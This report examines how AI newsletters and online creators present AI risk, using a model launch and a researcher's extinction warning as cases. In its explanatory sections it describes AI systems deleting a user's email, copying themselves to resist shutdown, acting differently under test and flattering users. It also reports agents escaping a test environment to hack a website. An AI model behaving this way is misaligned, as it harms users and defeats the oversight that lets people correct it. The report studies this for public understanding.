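# How AI newsletters and online creators present AI risk, and what the public takes from it

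## The ideas about AI risk, and how media pass them on

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause serious harm, either through how people use them or through how the systems themselves behave. Researchers have argued about it for decades in papers and at conferences. Most other people hear about it from the news, email newsletters, podcasts, or videos on YouTube or TikTok. Many of the videos, podcasts and posts on the subject are creator media, made by individuals or small teams with their own audiences.

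Little is known about which of these sources shape public opinion about AI. Tina Law, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, noticed this gap while writing a paper on how to govern the technology, UC Davis reports. Law is particularly worried that AI companies produce much of the public material on AI and have a stake in how governments regulate them. Law is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI to find out what people could be learning.

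### Alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant access to her email and asks it to get her inbox down to zero. She wants it to answer the messages that need a reply, file the rest and show her anything urgent. Instead, it deletes all 4,000 messages. The assistant followed her literal request but failed to pursue her goal, even though it had the skill to sort the mail properly.

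That gap is called misalignment. Greater skill can prevent an ordinary mistake, such as filing an invoice in the wrong folder, but it doesn't close this gap, because a more capable assistant with the same goal would empty the inbox faster.

Developers face a larger version of the woman's problem, since they cannot write down everything they want from a system that will talk to millions of people. They train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like being agreed with. One result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when doing so is untruthful or bad for the user. Alignment research is part of AI safety, the research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI, chiefly from systems that misbehave or escape control.

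### Four accounts of harm

People who warn about AI can have very different events in mind. In cases of misuse, a person sets out to hurt somebody with AI, and the software works as that person intends. For example, a swindler might clone a young man's voice from a few seconds of video, then phone his grandmother and beg for bail money. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the well-documented misuses, but note that systematic data on how common these are remains limited. They also treat cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as forms of malicious use. Governments commissioned this series of reviews after a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

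Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a company might put an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, in charge of its computers. If the agent's goals differ from the company's, engineers might try to switch it off and find that it has already copied itself to machines they cannot reach. This scenario requires both misalignment and a system capable enough to resist correction. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

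Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. It is the most extreme outcome of loss of control, but misuse could also lead to it, for instance if someone used AI to design a pandemic. Someone who says "AI could kill everyone" may therefore be thinking of either loss of control or misuse.

Other critics focus on AI already in use. Software that a company buys to screen job applicants might rank women below men with the same record because it learned from the company's old decisions. An illustrator might find that a picture generator can produce passable imitations of her drawings because its makers trained it on them. Work on AI ethics deals with fairness, privacy, labour, creative rights and accountability in such systems. It also covers job losses, on which the evidence is mixed. In *AI Safety Report 2026*, the German technology site heise online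 summarised findings by Bengio and colleagues, including early signs that total employment may hold steady while demand for beginners in creative professions falls.

In the last account, AI harms the user's own mind. For example, a lonely man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded signals, and the chatbot replies that he has noticed something other people miss. Some weeks later, he has stopped seeing his friends. A milder and far more common worry is that people who rely on AI to think for them become worse at thinking. heise online mentions initial findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

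These accounts overlap. When a sycophantic chatbot feeds a delusion, for example, its developer has an alignment problem, but the harm is to one person's mental health. Experts have also changed where they draw the boundary of AI safety. The 2025 edition of the international review, the best known on the subject, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those four topics to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. They kept job losses and threats to human autonomy as systemic risks. A newsletter writer who files copyright under AI safety is using the term loosely, but has some precedent in the 2025 edition.

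### Threat models

Because the word "risk" covers so much, it helps to ask what exactly a person expects to happen. Security engineers call the answer a threat model: an account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and by what steps. A complete one fills four slots:

- the cause, meaning who or what does the harm
- the mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from the cause to the damage
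- the victim
- the remedy, meaning what would prevent the harm or make it good

Take two invented people. Maria illustrates children's books and Tom writes software. A pollster asks both whether AI is dangerous, and both say yes.

| Slot | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Companies that train picture generators on artists' work without asking or paying | An AI system whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended |
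| Mechanism | Publishers buy cheap generated pictures, commissions dry up, and beginners never get a first job | The system behaves well in tests, gains access to money and computers, then resists correction |
| Victim | Illustrators, beginners first | Everyone |
| Remedy | Consent and payment for the use of drawings in training | A halt to training stronger systems until developers can check their goals |

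Maria and Tom gave the pollster the same answer, but their concerns call for different laws. Paying Maria for every drawing would not reduce the danger that worries Tom, and halting the training of stronger systems would still leave her competing with the picture generators already on sale.

The cause slot is the hardest of the four to pin down. Tom might well add that a company will build the dangerous system because it is racing its competitors, and then he and Maria would be blaming the same firms. They would still differ on the mechanism. The cause is also likely to be the first slot dropped from a sixty-second video, because it takes longest to explain. "AI could wipe us out" names the victim but only part of the cause. Listeners may fill in the rest from other sources, including films about armed robots, and come away with a threat model that no researcher holds.

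### Agenda setting and framing

Agenda setting is the effect of media on which issues people think about. In a classic study of the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue received in the news available there. The two rankings nearly matched. A match alone cannot show which came first, since editors also follow what the public cares about. To address this objection, Shanto Iyengar, Donald Kinder and colleagues ran experiments in the early 1980s. They added stories on a chosen problem, such as weaknesses in American defence, to the evening news that volunteers watched over several days. Those viewers came to rank the problem higher among their concerns, which researchers call an increase in its salience.

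Framing is the effect of media on how people think about an issue once it has their attention. A frame is a report's choice of cause, victim, blame and remedy. Robert Entman, whose 1993 definition most later work cites, described framing as selecting parts of reality to promote a view of the problem, its causes, its moral weight and its remedy. His list is similar to the four slots of a threat model because a frame suggests what to put in each slot.

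Two reporters could cover the example of the grandmother and the cloned voice differently. One writes about a gang of fraudsters and ends by advising families to agree on a password. The other writes about a company that sold a voice-cloning tool without checking who would use it, and ends by calling for such companies to be held liable. Both stories push AI up the agenda by about the same amount, but readers of the first learn to fear criminals while readers of the second learn to fear a careless industry, so the two groups will probably want different laws.

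Telling a story through one person can shift blame. In later experiments with American television news, Iyengar found that viewers who saw a report on a single poor person tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while viewers who saw a report on poverty as a national trend more often blamed society or government. It is an open question whether a story about one chatbot user has the same effect, because chatbots, unlike poverty, have not been the subject of decades of political argument.

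### Exposure, concern and understanding

Saying that a video or newsletter "had an effect" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own measure. Exposure is whether the message reached a person. Researchers can count views and opened emails, or ask people what they remember seeing. Concern is how much the danger worries someone. Researchers can ask people this directly in a survey, or ask how the danger ranks against other worries such as rent or crime. Understanding is whether the person can say what would cause the harm and by what steps. Researchers can learn this only by asking about the content itself, ideally with a question that people answer in their own words.

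None of these guarantees another. A subscriber can receive a careful essay on loss of control every week and delete it. A man can lie awake over a headline without knowing what the AI in it was supposed to have done. An engineer can recite Tom's threat model step by step and think it nonsense. Polls on fear of AI mostly measure concern, so they cannot show whether the public has absorbed a researcher's argument. Counting the themes in videos shows what viewers could have heard, but not what they believed afterwards.

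If subscribers to a newsletter about AI danger worry more than other people, the newsletter may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have subscribed. Researchers can separate these explanations with an experiment that randomly assigns what people read.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although a person's idea of what AI does differs from their willingness to use it. Biały and colleagues also warn against treating resistance to AI as a lack of knowledge, because culture, ethics and trust in institutions shape it as well. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys, another 12.4% used survey experiments, and just 3.2% analysed news media. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about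 how people answer questions about AI, but much less about what those people had read and watched beforehand. Artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, is central to many arguments about extinction but was almost absent from the empirical studies.

### How many people get news from newsletters and creators

There are good figures on exposure, at least, though they cover news in general and only the United States. The Pew Research Center, which polls a nationally representative panel, found that in August 2026, 88% of American adults got news from digital devices at least sometimes, compared with 63% who got it from television (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*).

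*Email Newsletters as a Source of News* (Lipka, Matsa and Tomasik, 2026) found that 30% of adults get news from newsletters at least sometimes, but only 6% do so often and 3% prefer them to every other source. The closest measure for creators is Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet*, which defines news influencers as people with a large social media following who often post about news or about political or social issues. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) has the newest figure for a single video platform. The share of Americans who regularly get news there has grown from 3% in 2020 to about one in five, and has levelled off since 2025.

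| Source of news | All US adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | What people reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email newsletters | 30% | 28% | 31% | Getting news there at least sometimes | August 2025 |
| News influencers | 21% | 38% | 8% | Getting news from them regularly | August 2025 |
| TikTok | 20% | 39% | 4% | Getting news there regularly | August 2026 |

The top row counts people who get news from newsletters "at least sometimes", a lower bar than "regularly", so it doesn't show that newsletters reach more people than influencers do. The rows also overlap, since many influencers post on TikTok, so they can't be added together. The 30% covers news on every subject, and Lipka and colleagues give no separate figure for newsletters about AI.

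Newsletters reach every age group about equally, and reach graduates (35%) somewhat more than people with no education beyond high school (25%). Influencers and TikTok reach the young far more than the old. A threat model that circulates only in newsletters will therefore reach a rather different public from one that circulates only in short videos.

Among people who get any news from newsletters, even rarely, 62% told Lipka and colleagues that they don't end up reading most of the ones they receive. The other 38%, roughly a fifth of all adults, read at least part of most of them. Summaries are the most widely read kind, with seven in ten newsletter readers at least sometimes reading news briefings, compared with six in ten for deep dives into a single issue. Many AI newsletters are also summaries. These daily digests briefly cover AI news and tools, are usually funded by advertising, and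 have little room to explain how AI could cause harm.

Newsletter readers have usually signed up, whereas people often come across videos by chance. Of those who regularly get news from influencers, 69% told Pew Research Center that they mostly happen to come across it. That group is about one in seven American adults. Among all American adults, 49% mostly come across news by chance, up from 39% in 2019, according to *More Americans getting news by chance rather than seeking it out* (2026), a local news report on another Pew survey. Someone who would never subscribe to anything about AI risk can still come across the subject while watching videos about other things.

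Of the people who regularly get news from influencers, 54% say a major reason is that influencers help them understand current events and civic issues. This figure reflects viewers' own impressions, since the survey did not test their knowledge.

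## How different newsletters cover the same model release

AI newsletters fall roughly into three groups: daily digests, newsletters from safety organisations and specialist writers, and newsletters by critics of the AI industry or its claims. The digests, which include The Neuron, claim by far the largest audiences. The Rundown AI claims more than two million readers and promises to show them how to use AI in their work. Superhuman AI claims more than a million and offers them news and tools "in just 3 minutes a day". Advertisers pay for the digests, and their messages can come before any news. TLDR AI (2026), another digest, opened its 10 June issue with an invitation to a webinar on pricing data infrastructure.

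Safety organisations write for people already interested in the dangers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, sends out the AI Safety Newsletter on policy and industry news and two others, one of essays by specialists and one on technical research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has a monthly newsletter and several narrower ones, including one on autonomous weapons. Specialist writers mostly work under their own names. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI about new research, co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Transformer covers the politics of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes several very long posts a week, in which he goes through what developers and users have written about each new model.

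The critics have less in common. In Marcus on AI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models are much less reliable than their makers claim. Brian Merchant's Blood in the Machine is about what automation does to workers, so its regular readers' threat models are probably closer to those of Maria, the illustrator, than to Tom's. AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did.

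| Newsletter | Audience its publisher claims | Income visible on its own pages |
|---|---|---|
| The Rundown AI | 2,000,000+ readers | Advertising; it also offers courses and a job board |
| Superhuman AI | 1 million+ readers | Sponsorships |
| TLDR AI | No figure in the issue | Sponsors |
| CAIS, three newsletters | No figure | Donors; no advertising and no paywall |
| Future of Life Institute, monthly newsletter | 40,000+ or 70,000+ subscribers | Not stated |

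Publishers have an incentive to report large subscriber counts, and the counts don't all measure the same thing. On one page, the Future of Life Institute says its monthly newsletter goes to "our 40,000+ subscribers", then asks visitors to join 70,000 others who get periodic updates. The larger number, which also appears on its *Archives* page, may include everyone on any of its mailing lists. The Rundown AI claims roughly 30 to 50 times as many people, depending on which figure is used. Some of them will rarely open it, since most American newsletter readers told Pew that they don't read most of what they receive.

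### The release of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class "that we've made safe for general use". The selected organisations got Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead.

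The launch was a good opportunity to explain AI risk because the danger was already part of the story. Anthropic had spent two months saying that the public could not safely have this kind of model, and then put one on sale. Its caution was mainly about misuse. For example, a criminal could ask the model to find an unknown flaw in software that a hospital runs and write the code to exploit it, and the hospital would lose access to its patients' records. The company can prevent this by passing such requests to a less capable model.

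That explanation takes about fifty words, so even a short digest could have fitted it in.

### What the digests told their readers

The Rundown AI's *Anthropic hands the public Mythos-class AI* made the launch its lead story, giving it about 220 of the issue's roughly 1,400 words. It reported that Mythos Preview had gone to more than 150 vetted partners and had found serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It also gave Fable 5's price and said that the model passes sensitive questions to the weaker Opus 4.8 and beats its rivals on benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

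Between a fifth and 36% of The Rundown AI's text concerns risk, depending on what counts. The lower figure covers only the bullet points on the software flaws and the rerouted questions. The higher figure adds the bullet point on Mythos 5's looser limits and the passing references to guardrails and restrictions. None of this text explains how anyone could come to harm. Of the four parts of a threat model, The Rundown AI gave the remedy, hinted at the mechanism and left out the cause and the victim, so a reader would know that Anthropic had restricted the model but would have to guess why.

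The item ends with a paragraph headed "Why it matters", in which the writers say that attention now turns to cost and access. They mention "lots of content restrictions" and that subscribers would have to pay extra from 22 June. The paragraph therefore presents the safeguards as an inconvenience to customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a news report from launch day, has a paragraph under the same heading, but it focuses on Anthropic's change of course. The company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model, then released a public version less than three months later. Axios made this point in 33 words, about half the length of The Rundown AI's paragraph.

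The rest of The Rundown AI's issue has little on danger either. The word "risks" appears once, in a suggested prompt for researching Google's shares. One line reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called it "really, really dangerous" that Anthropic discusses Claude's possible consciousness in its instructions to the model. The passage closest to misalignment is an advertisement from LaunchDarkly, a software company, for a product that corrects an AI agent that "acts unexpectedly in production", meaning after a business has put it to work. The advertisement presents this behaviour as a maintenance problem that the sponsor can fix.

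TLDR AI covered the launch in about 40 words. It used seven of them for safety, saying only that Anthropic applied "conservative safeguards" to Fable 5. It did not explain what the safeguards were for.

Superhuman AI devotes around 40% of its opening to danger or safeguards, a larger share than either of the other digests, but the danger mostly serves to make the product exciting. The issue begins by recalling that Anthropic had kept its most powerful model "under lock and key" as too dangerous for the public. It then announces that everyone can now have the same level of performance, and mentions the safety guardrails in brackets. The next sentence reports that Anthropic's launch post got 20 million views within hours.

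None of these passages mentions an alignment idea. The digests' writers are only partly responsible, because the restrictions they were reporting, on hacking and on biological and chemical knowledge, guard mainly against misuse. An accurate report of these restrictions would teach readers about criminals and weapons, but not about misalignment.

### What other newsletters added

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, opened *Behold Mythos!* with a sentence that presents Mythos 5 as able to crack software people had thought secure, and Fable 5 as a version that "limits what users can do in an unprecedented way". The Batch has long run technical news for people who build AI systems, so its readers have a practical interest in what a model will refuse to do.

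Engineers also read about a restriction that The Rundown AI and TLDR AI left out. Latent Space (2026), which publishes a digest called AINews, quoted an estimate that certain limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It added that developers of open AI models were "understandably upset". Louie's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, a weekly review for the Towards AI newsletter, explains that one safeguard could make the model perform worse on some machine-learning work, and that Anthropic apologised and reversed it two days after the launch.

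This may have been the most interesting part of the release for a reader trying to understand AI risk. A company might hold back help with AI research because it fears that AI will improve AI faster than people can check the results, and that people will eventually lose control. It might also have the ordinary business motive of not wanting to help its competitors. The Rundown AI's launch issue gave readers no reason to ask which motive applied.

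Louie could also report later events. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an order that, by Anthropic's account, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, which it did three days after the launch. It later restored them. A daily digest published on 10 June could not have included these events, so some of the difference between newsletters comes from their publication dates.

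The Future of Life Institute published ten issues of its monthly newsletter between February and November 2026, each with a one-line summary in the archive. Only the May summary announces a new model, Claude Mythos, under a headline about the alarm it caused in Washington, on Wall Street and in Westminster. The July issue was the first after the Fable 5 launch, but its summary mentions a presidential order on AI and companies' views on a pause, not Fable. The August summary announces "a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI" under the headline "The most urgent warning shot yet". Subscribers therefore see the vocabulary of AI safety before they open the newsletter. The institute seems to treat a new model as news mainly when it changes the political argument.

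Specialists do not always write about danger. Anthropic released a later version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, and a week afterwards Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, opened with price, speed and test scores. He advises readers to keep using the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most things and to use Fable 5.2, the "bazooka", for difficult, complex or long tasks. He takes charts of benchmark results from the model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, including its safety tests. Mowshowitz usually splits a major release over several posts and treats safety separately, so someone who opened only this post would find a guide to choosing a model.

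*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) also starts with what the model can do. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had used the model before its launch and judged it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. People often use that idea when arguing about extinction, but Mollick opens his essay by using it to describe how useful the model is. He illustrates this with a video the model made when he asked for something to impress his readers.

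The table sets three digest passages on Fable 5 beside the opening of Mowshowitz's post on Fable 5.2.

| | The Rundown AI | TLDR AI | Superhuman AI | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text compared | News item, about 220 words | News item, about 40 words | Opening paragraph, about 50 words | Opening part of a long post |
| Share on danger or safeguards | 20% to 36% | 18% | About 40% | Almost none |
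| Alignment ideas named | None | None | None | None |
| Explains how harm would happen | No | No | No | No |
| Cites the developer's safety report | No | No | No | Yes, for benchmark charts |
| What it tells the reader to do | Note the 22 June deadline | Nothing | Nothing | Save Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks |

Share of text is a poor guide to what a reader could learn, since Superhuman AI has the highest figure but explains no more than TLDR AI does. The row on how harm would happen is a better guide, and it is the same for all four newsletters.

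### Why the coverage might differ

No study has tested why newsletters treat the same release so differently, so any explanation is an inference from the issues themselves.

Lack of space may explain why TLDR AI says so little about hacking, since its two sentences also had to introduce two models. Space is a weaker explanation for The Rundown AI, which spent 190 words of the same issue on a farmer in Hokkaido who uses OpenAI's software to open and close his greenhouse vents. Its writers had room for fifty words on how a criminal might use Fable 5, but evidently thought the farmer would interest their readers more.

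That preference may come from the advertisers. The issue's two sponsors, Google for Startups and LaunchDarkly, were both promoting ways to build or manage AI agents. Their messages total about 180 words, nearly as many as the Fable story. These companies want to reach people keen to use AI, and a newsletter that regularly frightened its readers might be worth less to them. But nothing in the issue suggests that a sponsor influenced the story. The Rundown AI's readers signed up to learn how to use AI at work, so its writers might choose the same stories without sponsors. One could test this by comparing a digest with a newsletter that serves the same readers but is funded by subscriptions, or by checking whether a digest writes differently about danger when an AI company sponsors it.

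Tight deadlines and reliance on companies' own material probably matter too. A writer who must summarise a launch by the next morning has few other sources, and companies mostly announce what their models can do. The issue's three main news stories all came from AI companies: Anthropic's launch, a study Perplexity published with Harvard Business School, and OpenAI's profile of the farmer. Tina Law, the sociologist building the database of YouTube videos, worries about this kind of reliance.

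A writer with a personal following keeps subscribers by offering judgement or detail that they can't find elsewhere, since the price and benchmark scores are available anywhere. This favours longer coverage, but not necessarily more coverage of safety. Subscribers also value Mowshowitz's advice on when to pay for the stronger model.

Some newsletters come from safety organisations that depend on donations. Their donors give because they worry about AI's dangers, so these organisations would struggle to raise money if they stopped finding any. They also have campaigns to promote. The Future of Life Institute lists "our work" first among the things it promises subscribers, and six of its ten one-line summaries from 2026 advertise something it had done, such as a gathering in Washington, a legal brief or its own safety index. Its readers probably hear much more about risk than readers of The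 Rundown AI do, but they hear it from a group that wants particular laws. CAIS tells readers that it carries no advertising, so sponsors can't pressure it, though it may still have a point of view.

### The missing research

Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of AI newsletters, which would sort many issues into defined categories and count them. Close reading of single issues can show what a subscriber received on a given morning and catch things a count would miss, such as a danger that appears only in an advertisement, but it can't show what is typical. The Rundown AI returned to the subject after the government's order, with an issue headlined "Why 100+ security experts say the Fable 5 ban backfires". A regular reader may therefore have learned more about the dangers over two weeks than the launch issue suggests, or may have learned mainly that the ban was a mistake. The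 digests' coverage of Fable 5 also doesn't show how the critics handled it.

A proper study would need a year of issues from each kind of newsletter, including weeks in which nothing alarming happened. At least two people could independently sort the same issues, using the four slots of a threat model as categories, to see whether they agree. The study would also have to track what happens to a story over the following weeks.

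*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found that they prioritised different AI risks. Left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets also stressed different risks and used politicised language to describe them. Given how much news outlets differ, a single average for "AI newsletters" would probably hide large differences too.

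The study most relevant to specialist newsletters is *From Paperclips to Bombs*, which examines discussion on LessWrong, an online community where many arguments about AI risk took shape. The researchers first read posts closely and found two ways of talking about danger. One is abstract and concerns future systems, as in the thought experiment of an AI that uses up the world to make paperclips. The other concerns present systems and people who might use them to write malicious software or build bombs. The researchers then trained a program to recognise both across the whole collection, and found that the community's attention moved towards present dangers after ChatGPT appeared. The same two steps would work on newsletter archives, many of which are free online, and could show whether specialist newsletters have also moved towards present dangers, such as the misuse that Anthropic's restrictions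 on Fable 5 were meant to prevent.

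## How newsletters answered a researcher's warning of extinction

On the evening of 8 September 2026, three months after the Fable 5 launch, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

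Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who said senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

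The next day, Pfeiffer and Huo (2026) discussed the story on NPR, the American public radio network, in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*. Coxon soon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not survive another five years. Two more AI employees quit. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), an essay on a personal technology blog. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million. These figures measure exposure at most, since a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen.

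Nobody has established why this warning spread so much further. paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed it. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which had grown since the earlier resignations. He also mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so people already had an example of AI out of control. All of these could have contributed. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

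Some writers nearly missed the story because they were already so familiar with the subject. Yglesias (2026), who had been covering AI safety since 2021, told readers of his politics newsletter in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* that he had thought little of the resignation at first.

### A danger from companies

Brian Merchant, who writes Blood in the Machine, spent that week answering people who asked whether AI was going to kill them. His answer in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026) was no, but he said they should worry about the companies that build it. In his account, these companies have sold software meant to replace workers, given the government automatically generated kill lists and let their AI systems hack other businesses. He argues that the systems did these things because people programmed and directed them to, so the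 public can stop this by opposing the companies. He thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken but may help that opposition grow.

The hacks fit this argument less well than his other examples. People at OpenAI gave their agents a task, but Forlini describes the agents as escaping, which suggests that nobody wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The woman whose assistant deleted 4,000 emails had also given it an instruction. Merchant can still hold OpenAI responsible, since it built the agents and ran the test. Political pressure might make the company more careful, but its engineers would still need a way to keep an agent from committing crimes while it pursues a goal.

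Coxon, like Merchant, blames the companies. He wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes but feels it must get there first because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly. The two men disagree mainly about how AI does harm, as Maria and Tom did. Merchant thinks the systems do harm by serving their owners, while Coxon fears they will stop serving anyone.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist with a newsletter about technology and work, is as angry with the companies as Merchant but pays more attention to the software. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program running in a loop. It sends the goal and the current situation to a language model, gets back a next step, carries it out and starts again. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow class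 of agents that have hacking tools, a model without guardrails, few limits on their actions and days to run without supervision. He wants the companies to stop building these agents, which he says would cost them almost no revenue, though he gives no figures.

Newport describes the clearest mechanism in any of these newsletters, but it is probably not the one Hubinger had in mind. Newport writes about agents that already exist, while Hubinger said in a follow-up, which NDTV quoted, that the risk from present models was low. Hubinger was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round faster. Newport's headline also presents a warning about an accident as a threat.

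### The missing path to extinction

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon's claim that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, since Coxon worked at both companies and Hubinger backed him up. But Marcus sees little reason to trust their forecast, because training models doesn't teach anyone how the world works or how wars go.

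Marcus argues that AI could exterminate humanity only if it tried to take over, was superintelligent and survived attempts to unplug it. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over or will be any time soon. He expects superintelligence eventually but says it does not exist yet. Even if all three conditions held, someone would still have to explain how the machines would kill every last person, and Marcus has never seen this done well. In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Marcus considers the book the best attempt at an explanation but finds its extinction scenario unconvincing.

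Yudkowsky and Soares's standard reply to this kind of objection is that a novice playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed plan as proof of safety. But chess has fixed rules, and earlier games have shown how strong the grandmaster is, whereas Marcus disputes how much of an advantage intelligence would give in killing eight billion people spread across the planet.

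His objection is also weaker against disasters that some people survive. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that "most people could die" and saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely.

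Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, recursive self-improvement. His newsletter, Interconnects, is about how developers build models. He first sets out the believers' case. Progress is fast and relies heavily on AI tools, which already beat people in areas such as mathematics, so believers conclude that AI will do more and more of its own development until it surpasses people in every skill that matters. Lambert replies that human decisions still slow the work down and models remain weak at intuition and creativity. He therefore expects "lossy" self-improvement, with much smaller gains than insiders predict. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but would debate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or of biological disasters.

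Lambert mostly argues that AI will improve more slowly than Hubinger fears. Even if he is right, his argument is reassuring only if researchers learn to align AI as fast as it improves.

### Writers who passed the warning on

Other newsletters mainly relayed the warning, sometimes to people who would never subscribe to anything about AI. Andy Revkin published two posts on Coxon on 9 September in Sustain What, his newsletter about climate and sustainability. In one subtitle, he told readers they needed to "dig in on this" whether their concern was climate change, political change or anything else. In the other post, "Are We Cooked?", he pointed out that Anthropic's lead scientist for scalable oversight had endorsed a warning about the lack of oversight. Scalable oversight is research into how people can check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Climate readers are more likely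 to take "oversight" to mean regulation, so Revkin's play on the word presents an alignment problem as a political one.

The political writer Jack Hopkins put Hubinger's agreement in his headline. In *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026) also told readers that the danger might be easier to fix than the Cold War had been.

According to paddo, the safety specialist Zvi Mowshowitz called the public agreement a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief to themselves speak up once they see others do so, and encourage still more to do the same. Mowshowitz feared that models were gaining abilities faster than researchers were learning to align or monitor them. He also distinguished a model that behaves well in daily use from one that would remain safe when the stakes were highest. That distinction helps explain how Hubinger could call today's models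 low risk and still say that nobody has a plan for superintelligence.

The Rundown AI covered the resignation on 10 September in a main item of about 200 words, slightly shorter than its item on Fable 5 (Mink, 2026, *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate*). The item included Hubinger's estimate, the lack of a plan, the low risk from today's models, the danger of self-improvement and Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving models. So a digest can explain quite a lot about risk in 200 words when the risk is the news. The item was followed by an advertisement for recordings of a workplace software event and a guide to making websites easier for AI to find.

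The table gives each writer's threat model. Marcus's remedy comes from Newport, who mentions that Marcus had recently called for a boycott.

| Writer | Cause | Mechanism | Victim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Companies racing to build AI that improves itself | AI becomes superhuman before its makers understand it | Everyone | A coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban |
| Merchant | Companies seeking profit and power | Surveillance, hacking, kill lists and software that replaces workers | Workers and the people these systems watch or target | Public opposition to the companies |
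| Newport | Companies building unsupervised agents | Agents with hacking tools act on a model's suggestions for days | The general public | Stop building such agents |
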